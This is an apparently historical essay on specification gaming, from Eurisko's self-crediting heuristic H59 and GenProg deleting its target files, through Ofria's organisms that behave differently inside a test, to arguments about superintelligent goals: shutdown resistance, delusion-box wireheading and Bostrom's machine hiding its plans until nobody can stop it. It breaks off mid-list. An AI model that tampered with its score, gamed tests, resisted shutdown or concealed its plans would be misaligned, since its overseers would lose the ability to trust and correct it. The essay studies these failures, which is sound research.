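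The closest Wiener came to a probability was "more than likely" in 1960, and the word "may" later in the same sentence weakens it. In the 1964 interview he said that programming war games with artificial criteria of success was "likely to come out wrong", but he did not say how often or how badly. The only dated prediction about machines in the article came from some of his friends, who expected machines to play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years. Wiener declined to make any such prediction himself. He also gave no date by which a machine would win on points at the expense of what mattered. His 1964 claim was conditional on somebody building a machine of the right kind, so years passing without such a machine could not have counted against it.

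## Programs that met the letter of their goal, 1981–2012

Wiener died in 1964 without having seen a machine satisfy its instructions while defeating their purpose. From the 1980s, researchers recorded real cases, usually because the failure had interrupted their other work. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote one of the earliest good records.

### Eurisko and the fleet tournaments

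Lenat's program, Eurisko, looked for new concepts in whatever subject he gave it, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Every concept and heuristic had a Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that was meant to reflect how useful it had been. When energy guns kept losing simulated battles, for example, their Worth fell from 500 to 100.

The battles came from a war game in the science-fiction series Traveller. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, with about 50 design choices for each ship. The fleets then fight, and the better-designed one usually wins. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix of things under constraints, and had concluded that about 20 enormous ships made the best fleet.

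Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of roughly this kind. The program altered it, ran simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for the next alteration. The fleet it produced for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons in place of one huge gun. In a typical battle it lost more ships than the enemy but won because it had so many more to begin with. The first exchange of fire reduced it from 96 ships to about 81 and the enemy from 20 to 15. The count then fell to 70 against 11, and Eurisko still had 46 ships when the enemy was down to its last. The fleet won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game.

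Some of the winning features depended on odd details of the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the crew fell to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, still enough to run the ship at full strength, whereas a crew of 99 would have fallen to 10.

Eurisko found another feature of its fleet by accident. In one simulated battle, the losing side's only survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it, and Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship. This ship decided the final, because the rules let a player leave one ship at the front while the others withdrew for repairs. Lenat pointed out to his opponent that he could do this repeatedly until he won, and the opponent surrendered.

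For 1982 the organisers prohibited repairs and changed other rules, which removed the old loopholes but opened others. Eurisko then produced a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour, and won again. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers had announced the final rules only a week or so beforehand, and later threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time. Lenat did not enter again.

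Whether this was specification gaming depends on whose purpose we consider. Lenat wanted to win and Eurisko won, so from his point of view nothing went wrong, just as nothing had with Samuel's checkers program. But the game's designers meant the rules to represent a space navy, and the rules favoured fleets that no navy would build. Lenat acknowledged this, writing that Eurisko had found "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and that little of what it found might apply to real ships.

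Lenat's explanation was that any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to be incomplete and have rough edges. Human players mostly designed their fleets by analogy with real life, so they produced the sort of fleet the game's designers had anticipated. Eurisko had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. This is close to a general account of specification gaming, in which a search that does not share people's assumptions exploits gaps in an incomplete set of rules. But Lenat presented it as good news, because he could use it to identify which subjects suited automatic discovery.

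Lenat read through Eurisko's results every morning, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win, though he wrote that all the loopholes had come from the program.

### Heuristic H59

The same paper describes a failure that did defeat Lenat's purpose. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat's team was excited but could not see what made H59 so good. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

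Lenat wanted Worth to show which heuristics were helping. Eurisko evidently calculated it partly from the record of who had discovered what, and H59 could write to that record, so it gained credit without discovering anything. This is reward tampering, but it required no planning by the program. Eurisko made new heuristics by altering old ones, and Worth affected which of them it used, so once an alteration produced a rule like H59, the rule's high Worth helped keep it in use.

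The team found this hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally put a small amount of code at a separate level that the rest of the system could not modify.

Lenat gives no date for H59, but three heuristics that he wrote by hand for the war game are numbered H61 to H63. If the heuristics were numbered in the order they were created, Eurisko had produced H59 before the tournament of July 1981.

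Later versions of the story omit the remedy. Johnson wrote in 1984 that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat" but did not mention the protected code, and *Examples of AI's behaving badly* repeats his wording. A reader's comment on that page mentions code that Eurisko could not access, but as the fix for a different problem, in which the program supposedly kept shutting itself down overnight because it had concluded that doing nothing was better than doing something wrong. The reader cites no source and may have garbled another bug that Lenat reports alongside H59, in which a heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had created. That heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko chose to eliminate, which solved the problem.

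### Falling creatures and an overloaded brake

Most of the cases from the 1990s and 2000s involve evolutionary algorithms. Many of the details below come from anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected.

Sims scored his creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall creatures could score well by falling over, which turned their stored energy into speed. The physics was correct, so Sims changed the test by letting each body settle before he measured its speed.

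His jumping creatures instead exploited an error in the simulator's collision code, which threw a creature into the air if it knocked two corners of its own body together in a certain way. The score was reasonable in this case, and Sims corrected the code.

Peter Krcah later built on Sims's work and tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the evolved creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were tall towers that scored well without moving at all. Krcah therefore switched to measuring how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Standing still no longer scored, but some very tall creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as well as before. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long pole. Each one kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and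 fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. The scores alone looked like a breakthrough, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creatures move.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, and his score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

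This made him suspicious. He could find no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. Some of the solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after 999,999. A force of zero causes no stress, so the simulator gave these solutions perfect scores, although a real brake that pulled this hard would presumably have wrecked the aircraft.

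In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an unlimited board. One student's evolved program won many games by playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their internal model of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The developers of *NERO*, a 2005 game in which players train robots, wanted the robots to learn to walk around walls. Instead the robots learned to wiggle straight up them, using a little-known bug in the game engine that the developers fixed before release.

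### What experts forgot to ask for

Some scores failed because specialists left out things they considered too obvious to mention. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was, by its formal specification, twice as good as two designs that earlier researchers thought were probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological criterion as the score. Their algorithm found layouts with very high scores, but an expert in seismic data said nobody with the slightest experience could accept these heaps of chaotic shapes as a solution.

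William Punch's work with a group of physicists illustrates how little one correction may achieve. They were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The account gives no date, so the work may date from after 2012.

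### Programs judged by tests

GenProg, a system from 2009, repairs faulty programs by evolving altered versions of them. Its fitness function is the number of user-written tests that a version passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output's numbers were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

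In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly earned perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One version had deleted the files, so the test had nothing to compare and gave every version a perfect score. In a third project, the researchers limited each program's processor time to prevent any from running indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. In all three cases the researchers changed the score or prohibited the behaviour, and eventually obtained working repairs.

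Lehman and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Westley Weimer for the empty-list example. That is just too late for the period before deep learning, although the event itself probably happened earlier. The deleted-files example more clearly belongs to the period, because its source is a 2010 paper.

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system measured each new mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while but then began to rise again, and Ofria had to correct the test twice.

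Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but some tasks sped up copying, and organisms now evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that did such a task half the time had an even chance of passing, and the survivors still gained some speed afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by replacing the separate test with tracking in the normal environment, where he followed copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

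### Circuits that used their surroundings

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, using a chip that software can rewire. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it depended on the temperature of his laboratory and on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. When he disabled components that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically.

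The circuit did what the score required, and Lehman and colleagues list it among the valid solutions. It is a failure only if the designer also wanted it to work in a warmer room or on another chip. The score did not measure this, because Thompson tested every candidate in the same conditions. To get a portable circuit, he would have had to vary the chip and the temperature during the search.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a clearer failure. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own. One of their circuits instead worked as a radio, picking up a signal from nearby computer equipment and passing it on. If circuits are scored only on their output signal, such a radio can score as well as an oscillator, even though it would stop working if somebody moved the computer.

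### The bicycle and the soccer robot

A reinforcement learning agent that starts by acting at random may never reach a distant goal, and then it has no reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add small rewards for partial progress, which is called shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, they rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away, so the agent rode in circles. Andre and Teller had the same problem with a soccer robot. They rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and it vibrated beside the ball to touch it as often as possible.

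Arithmetic shows why the bicycle goes in circles. Suppose it starts 10 metres from the goal and can ride a small loop in four steps, moving to 9 metres away, then 8, 9 and 10. The agent earns one point for each metre of progress.

| Step | Distance to goal | Reward for progress only | With a matching charge for retreat | Potential-based reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
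| 2 | 9 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 0 | −1 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 9 to 10 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Whole loop | back to 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.39 after discounting |

When the reward counts only progress towards the goal, each lap earns 2 points and returns the bicycle to where it started. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 points and ends the ride, so six laps, worth 12, earn more. A large bonus for arriving only raises the number of laps needed to beat the direct ride. With a bonus of 100 points, the direct ride earns 110, but an agent with time for 56 laps can earn 112 by circling. Subtracting a point for each metre the bicycle moves away from the goal reduces the reward for a lap to zero.

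### The shaping theorem

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this remedy. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s in which the agent might find itself. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an added reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its original reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point received one step from now is worth 0.99 points today. The theorem states that an added reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

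The proof is short. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards, after discounting, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the agent continues, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

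The last column of the table uses a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. The loop earns 0.39, but this is no more than the bicycle would earn by staying 10 metres from the goal for four steps, at 0.1 per step before discounting. Over an unlimited time, circling, standing still and riding straight to the goal all earn the same 10 points of added reward, but only the direct ride also earns the reward for arriving.

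The soccer robot could have had a potential of 1 while it was touching the ball and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, making contact would give a reward of 0.99. Breaking contact at the next step would give a reward of −1, which discounting changes to −0.99, so the total reward from each vibration would be zero.

The theorem requires the potential to be zero in every state where an episode can end. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent may gain by finishing in one place rather than another. A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal meets this condition at the goal, where the distance is zero, but not where the bicycle falls over and the episode stops.

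Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the added reward depends on the agent's states and actions but does not have this form, it changes the best policy for at least one combination of environment and original reward. Another form may still work for a designer who knows the environment well, but it is not guaranteed to work in an unknown one.

The theorem protects the original reward, whether or not that reward is any good. Potential-based shaping would not stop the textbook's vacuum cleaner from dumping its dirt, because dumping is the best policy under its original score. The theorem also does not guarantee that a real program will find the best policy. But it completely removes one way of misspecifying a reward, which is more than any of the individual repairs achieved.

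### Wrong scores, faulty simulators and altered scoring

The cases fall into three groups according to what the designers had to change.

| What was at fault | Clear cases | What needed changing |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Sims's falling creatures, Krcah's towers, the empty list, the sleeping programs, the bicycle, the soccer robot | What the score measures |
| The simulator | Sims's self-colliding creatures, Feldt's brake, the wall-climbing robots, Punch's carbon atoms | The simulated physics |
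| Access to the scoring | H59, the deleted target files | What the program is able to modify |

A machine can't exploit a simulator's bugs outside the simulator, so Feldt's brake would have obviously failed at its first real landing. But a wrong score is still wrong in the real world. A real robot can score well on speed by falling over, and the soccer robot did touch the ball by vibrating. Cases with a wrong score are therefore better evidence than simulator bugs for Wiener's worry about incomplete purposes.

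Some cases do not fit the groups neatly. The crew rule in Traveller simulated a damaged ship poorly, but was also part of the official definition of winning. Ofria's score measured the right quantity, but in the wrong place. The five-in-a-row program won under the competition's rules by exploiting faults in its opponents.

Only two examples here involve altered scoring, and one is stronger than the other. In the weaker one, deleting the target files gave every version of the program full marks, so the version that deleted them gained no advantage over the rest. The search had found the deletion by chance, and doing it did not lower the program's score. In the stronger one, H59 raised its own Worth, and Eurisko rated it more highly for that reason. This is the only case described here in which a program gained an advantage by tampering with its score. In both examples the program could modify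 the data that its score depended on, which a circuit on Thompson's chip could not do.

### The lessons people drew

Most of these researchers treated the failure as a bug and drew no wider lesson. The few who did mostly saw it as useful. Sims, who wrote in 1994 that creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. Schoenauer and his colleagues titled their 1999 paper on the rock layouts *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers*. Feldt later proposed using evolutionary search to test software and to clarify what engineers require of it, and others came to count his papers among the important early works of search-based software engineering.

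These claims are about evolutionary algorithms in general, so they go further than a report of one mishap. They also rest on the assumption that a person will check the results and correct the score before anything depends on it. That was a safe assumption for simulated creatures, but Wiener had worried about machines too fast for anyone to correct in time.

Lenat came closest to a principle about reward tampering when he observed that rules with access to all of Eurisko's code could reach any safeguard written in it, but he applied this only to Eurisko. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the only general result that a designer could apply without first seeing a failure. Russell had heard about the soccer robot from the people who trained it. Four years before the theorem, he and Norvig had published the footnote about the agent that brings in dirt to clean up. When he argued in 2014 that optimisers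 push neglected variables to extremes, he had known of real examples for about 15 years.

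## Arguments about goals given to advanced AI, 2001–2014

Lenat, Sims and the others had working programs, so they could correct a bad score and try again. From about 2001, a few writers asked what would happen if nobody could do the same with a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost everything. Nobody had built one, so they had to argue from premises about how it would work.

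Some of these arguments started from small failures. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro retells the story of Eurisko's heuristic H59 as an example of a weakness that any self-modifying system would have to guard against. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to turn in circles.

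Two more assumptions must hold for a failed proxy to cause a disaster. The machine must be able to act on much more of the world, including its own hardware and the people supervising it, and those people must be unable to correct it once they notice the mistake. These arguments therefore claim both that a proxy will fail and that the failure will be catastrophic, and a reader can accept the first claim without the second.

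### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, normally wrote about computer visualisation. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about 100 years. He doubted that laws could control them, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines a motive instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more powerful learning machines as the source of their reward.

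Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. If one person's happiness is 2 and another's is 8, the average is 5, and it rises to 8 when the unhappy one dies. He also advised against rewarding a machine for being with people, because people may want to be alone. Hibbard therefore warned about specification gaming twice in a column that people now remember mainly as an example of the mistake.

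### Smiley faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted the proposal. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If so, a superintelligence hard-wired to that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had gone straight from Hibbard's proposal to the story of the army's tank detector, which used a kind of network Hibbard had never suggested. He also complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation and ignored a 2004 revision of the proposal. In that revision, the machine would keep relearning what human happiness is, guided by people's agreement, while a separate process learned which behaviour produced happiness by that definition. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), his main objection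 became that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered the first email the next day. He wrote that an AI is its code, so it is not given the code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing. In a second reply, which Hibbard quoted on 15 June, he distinguished between being able to tell two things apart and putting them in different classes. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits every example, and so does a rule that also accepts smileys. The examples therefore cannot determine which rule the machine learns.

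A picture made of three black or white pixels can take eight forms, and there are 2⁸, or 256, rules for sorting those eight into two classes. Labelling five of them still leaves 2³, or eight, rules that fit the labels. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) does the same calculation for pictures 256 pixels square. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures, and the number of rules for sorting them is 2 raised to that number. What a machine learns therefore depends heavily on its inductive bias, its built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well.

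This resolves the contradiction, because a machine could notice every difference between a smiley and a face and still count both as smiles. But it does not show that a machine would do so. No learning program treats all those rules as equally likely, and a program's bias might be close enough to ours. Hibbard replied that people agree on what counts as human, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for agreeing.

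Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky made the stronger objection that even a perfect smile recogniser would not help. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. He thought the 2004 revision would fare no better, since the machine could mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes. A commenter on the post added that the programmers' smiles would be trivial compared with what the machine could produce later, so its main motive for behaving well early on would be to trick them.

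An AI could cause the permanent smiles even if it classified smiles correctly, because a smile is a proxy for happiness and it could produce one without making anybody happy.

### What Hibbard conceded

By 15 June 2006 Hibbard had rejected hard-wired recognition of emotions, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column. He still thought that long-term human happiness was the right source of reward, and asked Yudkowsky to criticise a better version of the idea. The machine would treat dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no incentive to kill miserable people. It would also combine people's happiness so that changing the number of people earned no reward, and count unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Yudkowsky called this rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, which was rude, but each condition does close only a loophole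 that somebody has already thought of.

In September 2012, Hibbard admitted an error, though not the one Yudkowsky had accused him of. By then his proposal rewarded a machine for people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepts that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited this point to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, and declared the smiley-face argument moot. Yet his error closely resembles the 2008 scenario of permanent smiles, because in both cases the machine identifies its target correctly and then alters people to produce it.

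Yudkowsky had abandoned some early ideas too. In 2001 he published his own design for a benevolent machine, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In 2006 he told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of a positive proposal in it that he would still call correct.

They argued almost entirely about whether the proxy would fail. Hibbard had written in 2001 that machine intelligence would tend towards a monopoly of one or a few very large minds in contact with everyone. Both men already accepted that such a machine would be dangerous if it had the wrong goal, so their exchange hardly tested that claim.

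### Paperclips

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the paperclip example in his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The argument has three premises:

- A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including making as many paperclips as possible.
- It would resist attempts to change that goal, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.
- It would be powerful enough to get its way.

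Bostrom concludes that such a machine would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would not need to be hostile to do this. Yudkowsky later made the same point in a list of premises, writing that people are made of atoms that the machine can use for paperclips. The economist Bryan Caplan answered the premises one by one. He readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found some of the other premises too full of jargon to judge.

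The example does little to explain why a proxy would fail. Bostrom suggests that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal, but he does not describe the mistake. The machine makes paperclips, as its goal requires, and never stops. It does not find a clever loophole. Wiener's bottle factory had the same defect but only bankrupted its owner, whereas the paperclip machine destroys the world. That difference comes entirely from the third premise, about power. The fault in the goal does nothing to support that premise.

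### Protecting the score or counterfeiting it

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, tried to derive what almost any powerful machine would do, whatever its goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. More computing power and energy would help it win, so it will try to acquire them.

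The robot will also keep its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. If it adopted one that favored burning books, it would win fewer chess games, so a robot that cares about chess will not switch. Omohundro allowed for three exceptions: a strange utility function might refer to its own stored value, a utility function that took up a lot of memory might be worth trimming, and a machine might add a preference for revenge to deter attackers.

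He then considered wireheading. The robot has a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can simply change the register without playing chess. If its goal is to win actual games, a false count does not help it. This distinction resembles Russell and Norvig's advice about scoring vacuum cleaners. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro therefore expected most powerful systems to protect their measurements from corruption rather than cheat.

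Omohundro's chess robot would still be dangerous if its goal were defined over real games rather than a register. It would resist being switched off and take resources regardless of whom it hurt, because its goal covers only chess. The danger he describes therefore depends on what the goal leaves out and on how much the machine can do.

Lenat's protected code stopped H59, but Omohundro argued that a truly intelligent system would treat any such barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building another machine to make the forbidden change. Eurisko is not evidence either way, because it had no general ability to plan around obstacles.

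### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau stated the question about registers mathematically. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an ideal maximiser would do.

Ring and Orseau place a device called the delusion box between the world and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs any observation the agent chooses.

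Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ mainly in what gives them utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number contained in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
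| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent takes a few lines. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Using it is therefore better once

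P > Pr + 1 − P, or P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent expects an honest reward of 0.5, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it may wait until it is 91 per cent sure. Both of these levels of certainty are upper limits.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it could fake the right observations in three steps but would need ten to actually reach the goal, faking is worth 2⁷, or 128, times as much, so the agent will use the box once it assigns more than a 1 in 128 chance to having one.

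The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argued this for an ideal version that already knows its true environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserved "theorem" for more rigorous results.

In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can also change the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that already gives itself a reward of 1 at every step cannot gain more, but it could lose that reward if the environment rewrote its code. In a simplified case, they found that this agent's best behaviour was identical to that of an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact. They suggested that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating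 or eliminating threats.

An agent absorbed in its own fake rewards might still become dangerous in this way. But the paper does not show that it would harm people. That would depend on whether they threatened it and what it could do to them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, thought that a reinforcement learner might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

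Ring and Orseau's result is compatible with Omohundro's. Their reinforcement learner has a utility function defined over its inputs, like the robot that maximises a register, so it can satisfy that function by faking the inputs. Neither result establishes when an ordinary program would start to cheat. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has learned enough about its surroundings to suspect that the box exists. The program on the simulated bicycle could never have learned that much.

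### Learning the goal

Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*, appeared at the same 2011 conference. He argued that an agent built to maximise reward has reward as its goal, whatever its designers hoped to teach it by handing rewards out. His remedy was to make the agent uncertain about its utility function and let it learn. For each possible future history h, a value learner calculates

Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

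summed over all the candidate utility functions U. Here U(h) is how good the history would be if U were correct, and P(U | h) is how probable the evidence in that history makes U. The agent chooses the action with the highest average value over the histories that might follow.

The vacuum cleaner illustrates this. A single cleaning scored 60 for clean squares and 10 for dirt sucked up, while dumping and sucking scored 30 on both. Suppose the cleaner is uncertain which measure its owner cares about and gives probability p to clean squares. Cleaning once is then worth 60p + 10(1 − p), and dumping is worth 30, so a p above 0.4 is enough for the cleaner to clean once instead of dumping. A cleaner that was certain its owner cared about the dirt score would dump.

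But the answer depends on the units. If each piece of dirt counted for 2 points, p would have to exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone also still has to write the rule for what counts as evidence about U. If the rule accepts a person's approval no matter how the machine obtained it, the machine may do best by pressuring people to approve of something easy. With Dewey's design, a misspecification can occur in this rule instead of in a list of everything people value. That may be an improvement, since the rule could be easier to get right.

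Hibbard worked on a related remedy, a utility function applied to the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The agent then gains nothing by faking an observation if its model correctly represents the observation as fake. Hibbard acknowledged in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the remedy needs an accurate model, but he considered this a minor drawback because an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

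### Would the machine know what we meant?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) addressed the most common objection to these stories, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely understand its instructions. He introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his examples, a machine told to make us smile paralyses our faces into smiles. If it is also told not to touch our facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make us happy implants electrodes in our pleasure centres.

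Bostrom agreed that the machine might know we meant something else. But its goal would still be the one in its code, so it would care about our intentions only when knowing them was useful, for example in hiding its plans until nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky had made similar arguments for years, including in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, though people later disputed what the essay meant.

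In the same year, Richard Loosemore of Wells College published a fuller version of the objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014). He imagines the programmers telling the machine that its plan to drug everyone results from a design error. He argues that any intelligent machine knows its reasoning can go wrong, and that the programmers' warning is strong evidence that it has. In his view, the disaster happens only if the machine replies that it does not care. Loosemore thought this incoherent, and predicted that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

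His argument confuses mistakes in a machine's beliefs with mistakes in its goal. A machine can doubt its beliefs, including those about what the programmers meant, and still have a definite goal. When the programmers complain, it can agree that they meant something else, but it will change its plans only if its goal refers to what they meant. The rat catchers of Hanoi presumably understood that the government wanted fewer rats, but they let the animals go anyway.

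Loosemore's argument about design was stronger. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the machine's goal against its programmers' wishes, but objected that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine instructed to consult them first would do that without consulting them. Yudkowsky's objection works if satisfaction is another score to maximise, but is much weaker if consulting people is a condition that every action has to meet, although someone would then have to define what counts as consulting.

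Loosemore also pointed out that the arguments assume a machine that reasons from explicit statements and maximises an explicit utility function. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints jointly shape every decision, as he believed they do in the human brain, so that no single badly worded goal could dominate. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of that design, and found no example of the other kind with human-level ability. This is a fair criticism of Omohundro's claim about almost every powerful system, but it does not establish that Loosemore's preferred design is safe. People also exploit badly written rules, and no person has had the power that these arguments assume.

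## Stating what an old passage claims

Readers still disagree about what some of these authors were claiming, and the arguments have become sharper now that there are real systems to compare the claims with. Anyone who knows how things turned out can easily read the outcome into an old sentence. Completing the claim sheet first is a precaution against this. The sheet has seven entries:

- the kind of statement (report, warning, argument or forecast), with any hedging words copied exactly
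- the system it concerns, in the author's own terms
- the mechanism, meaning how the failure comes about
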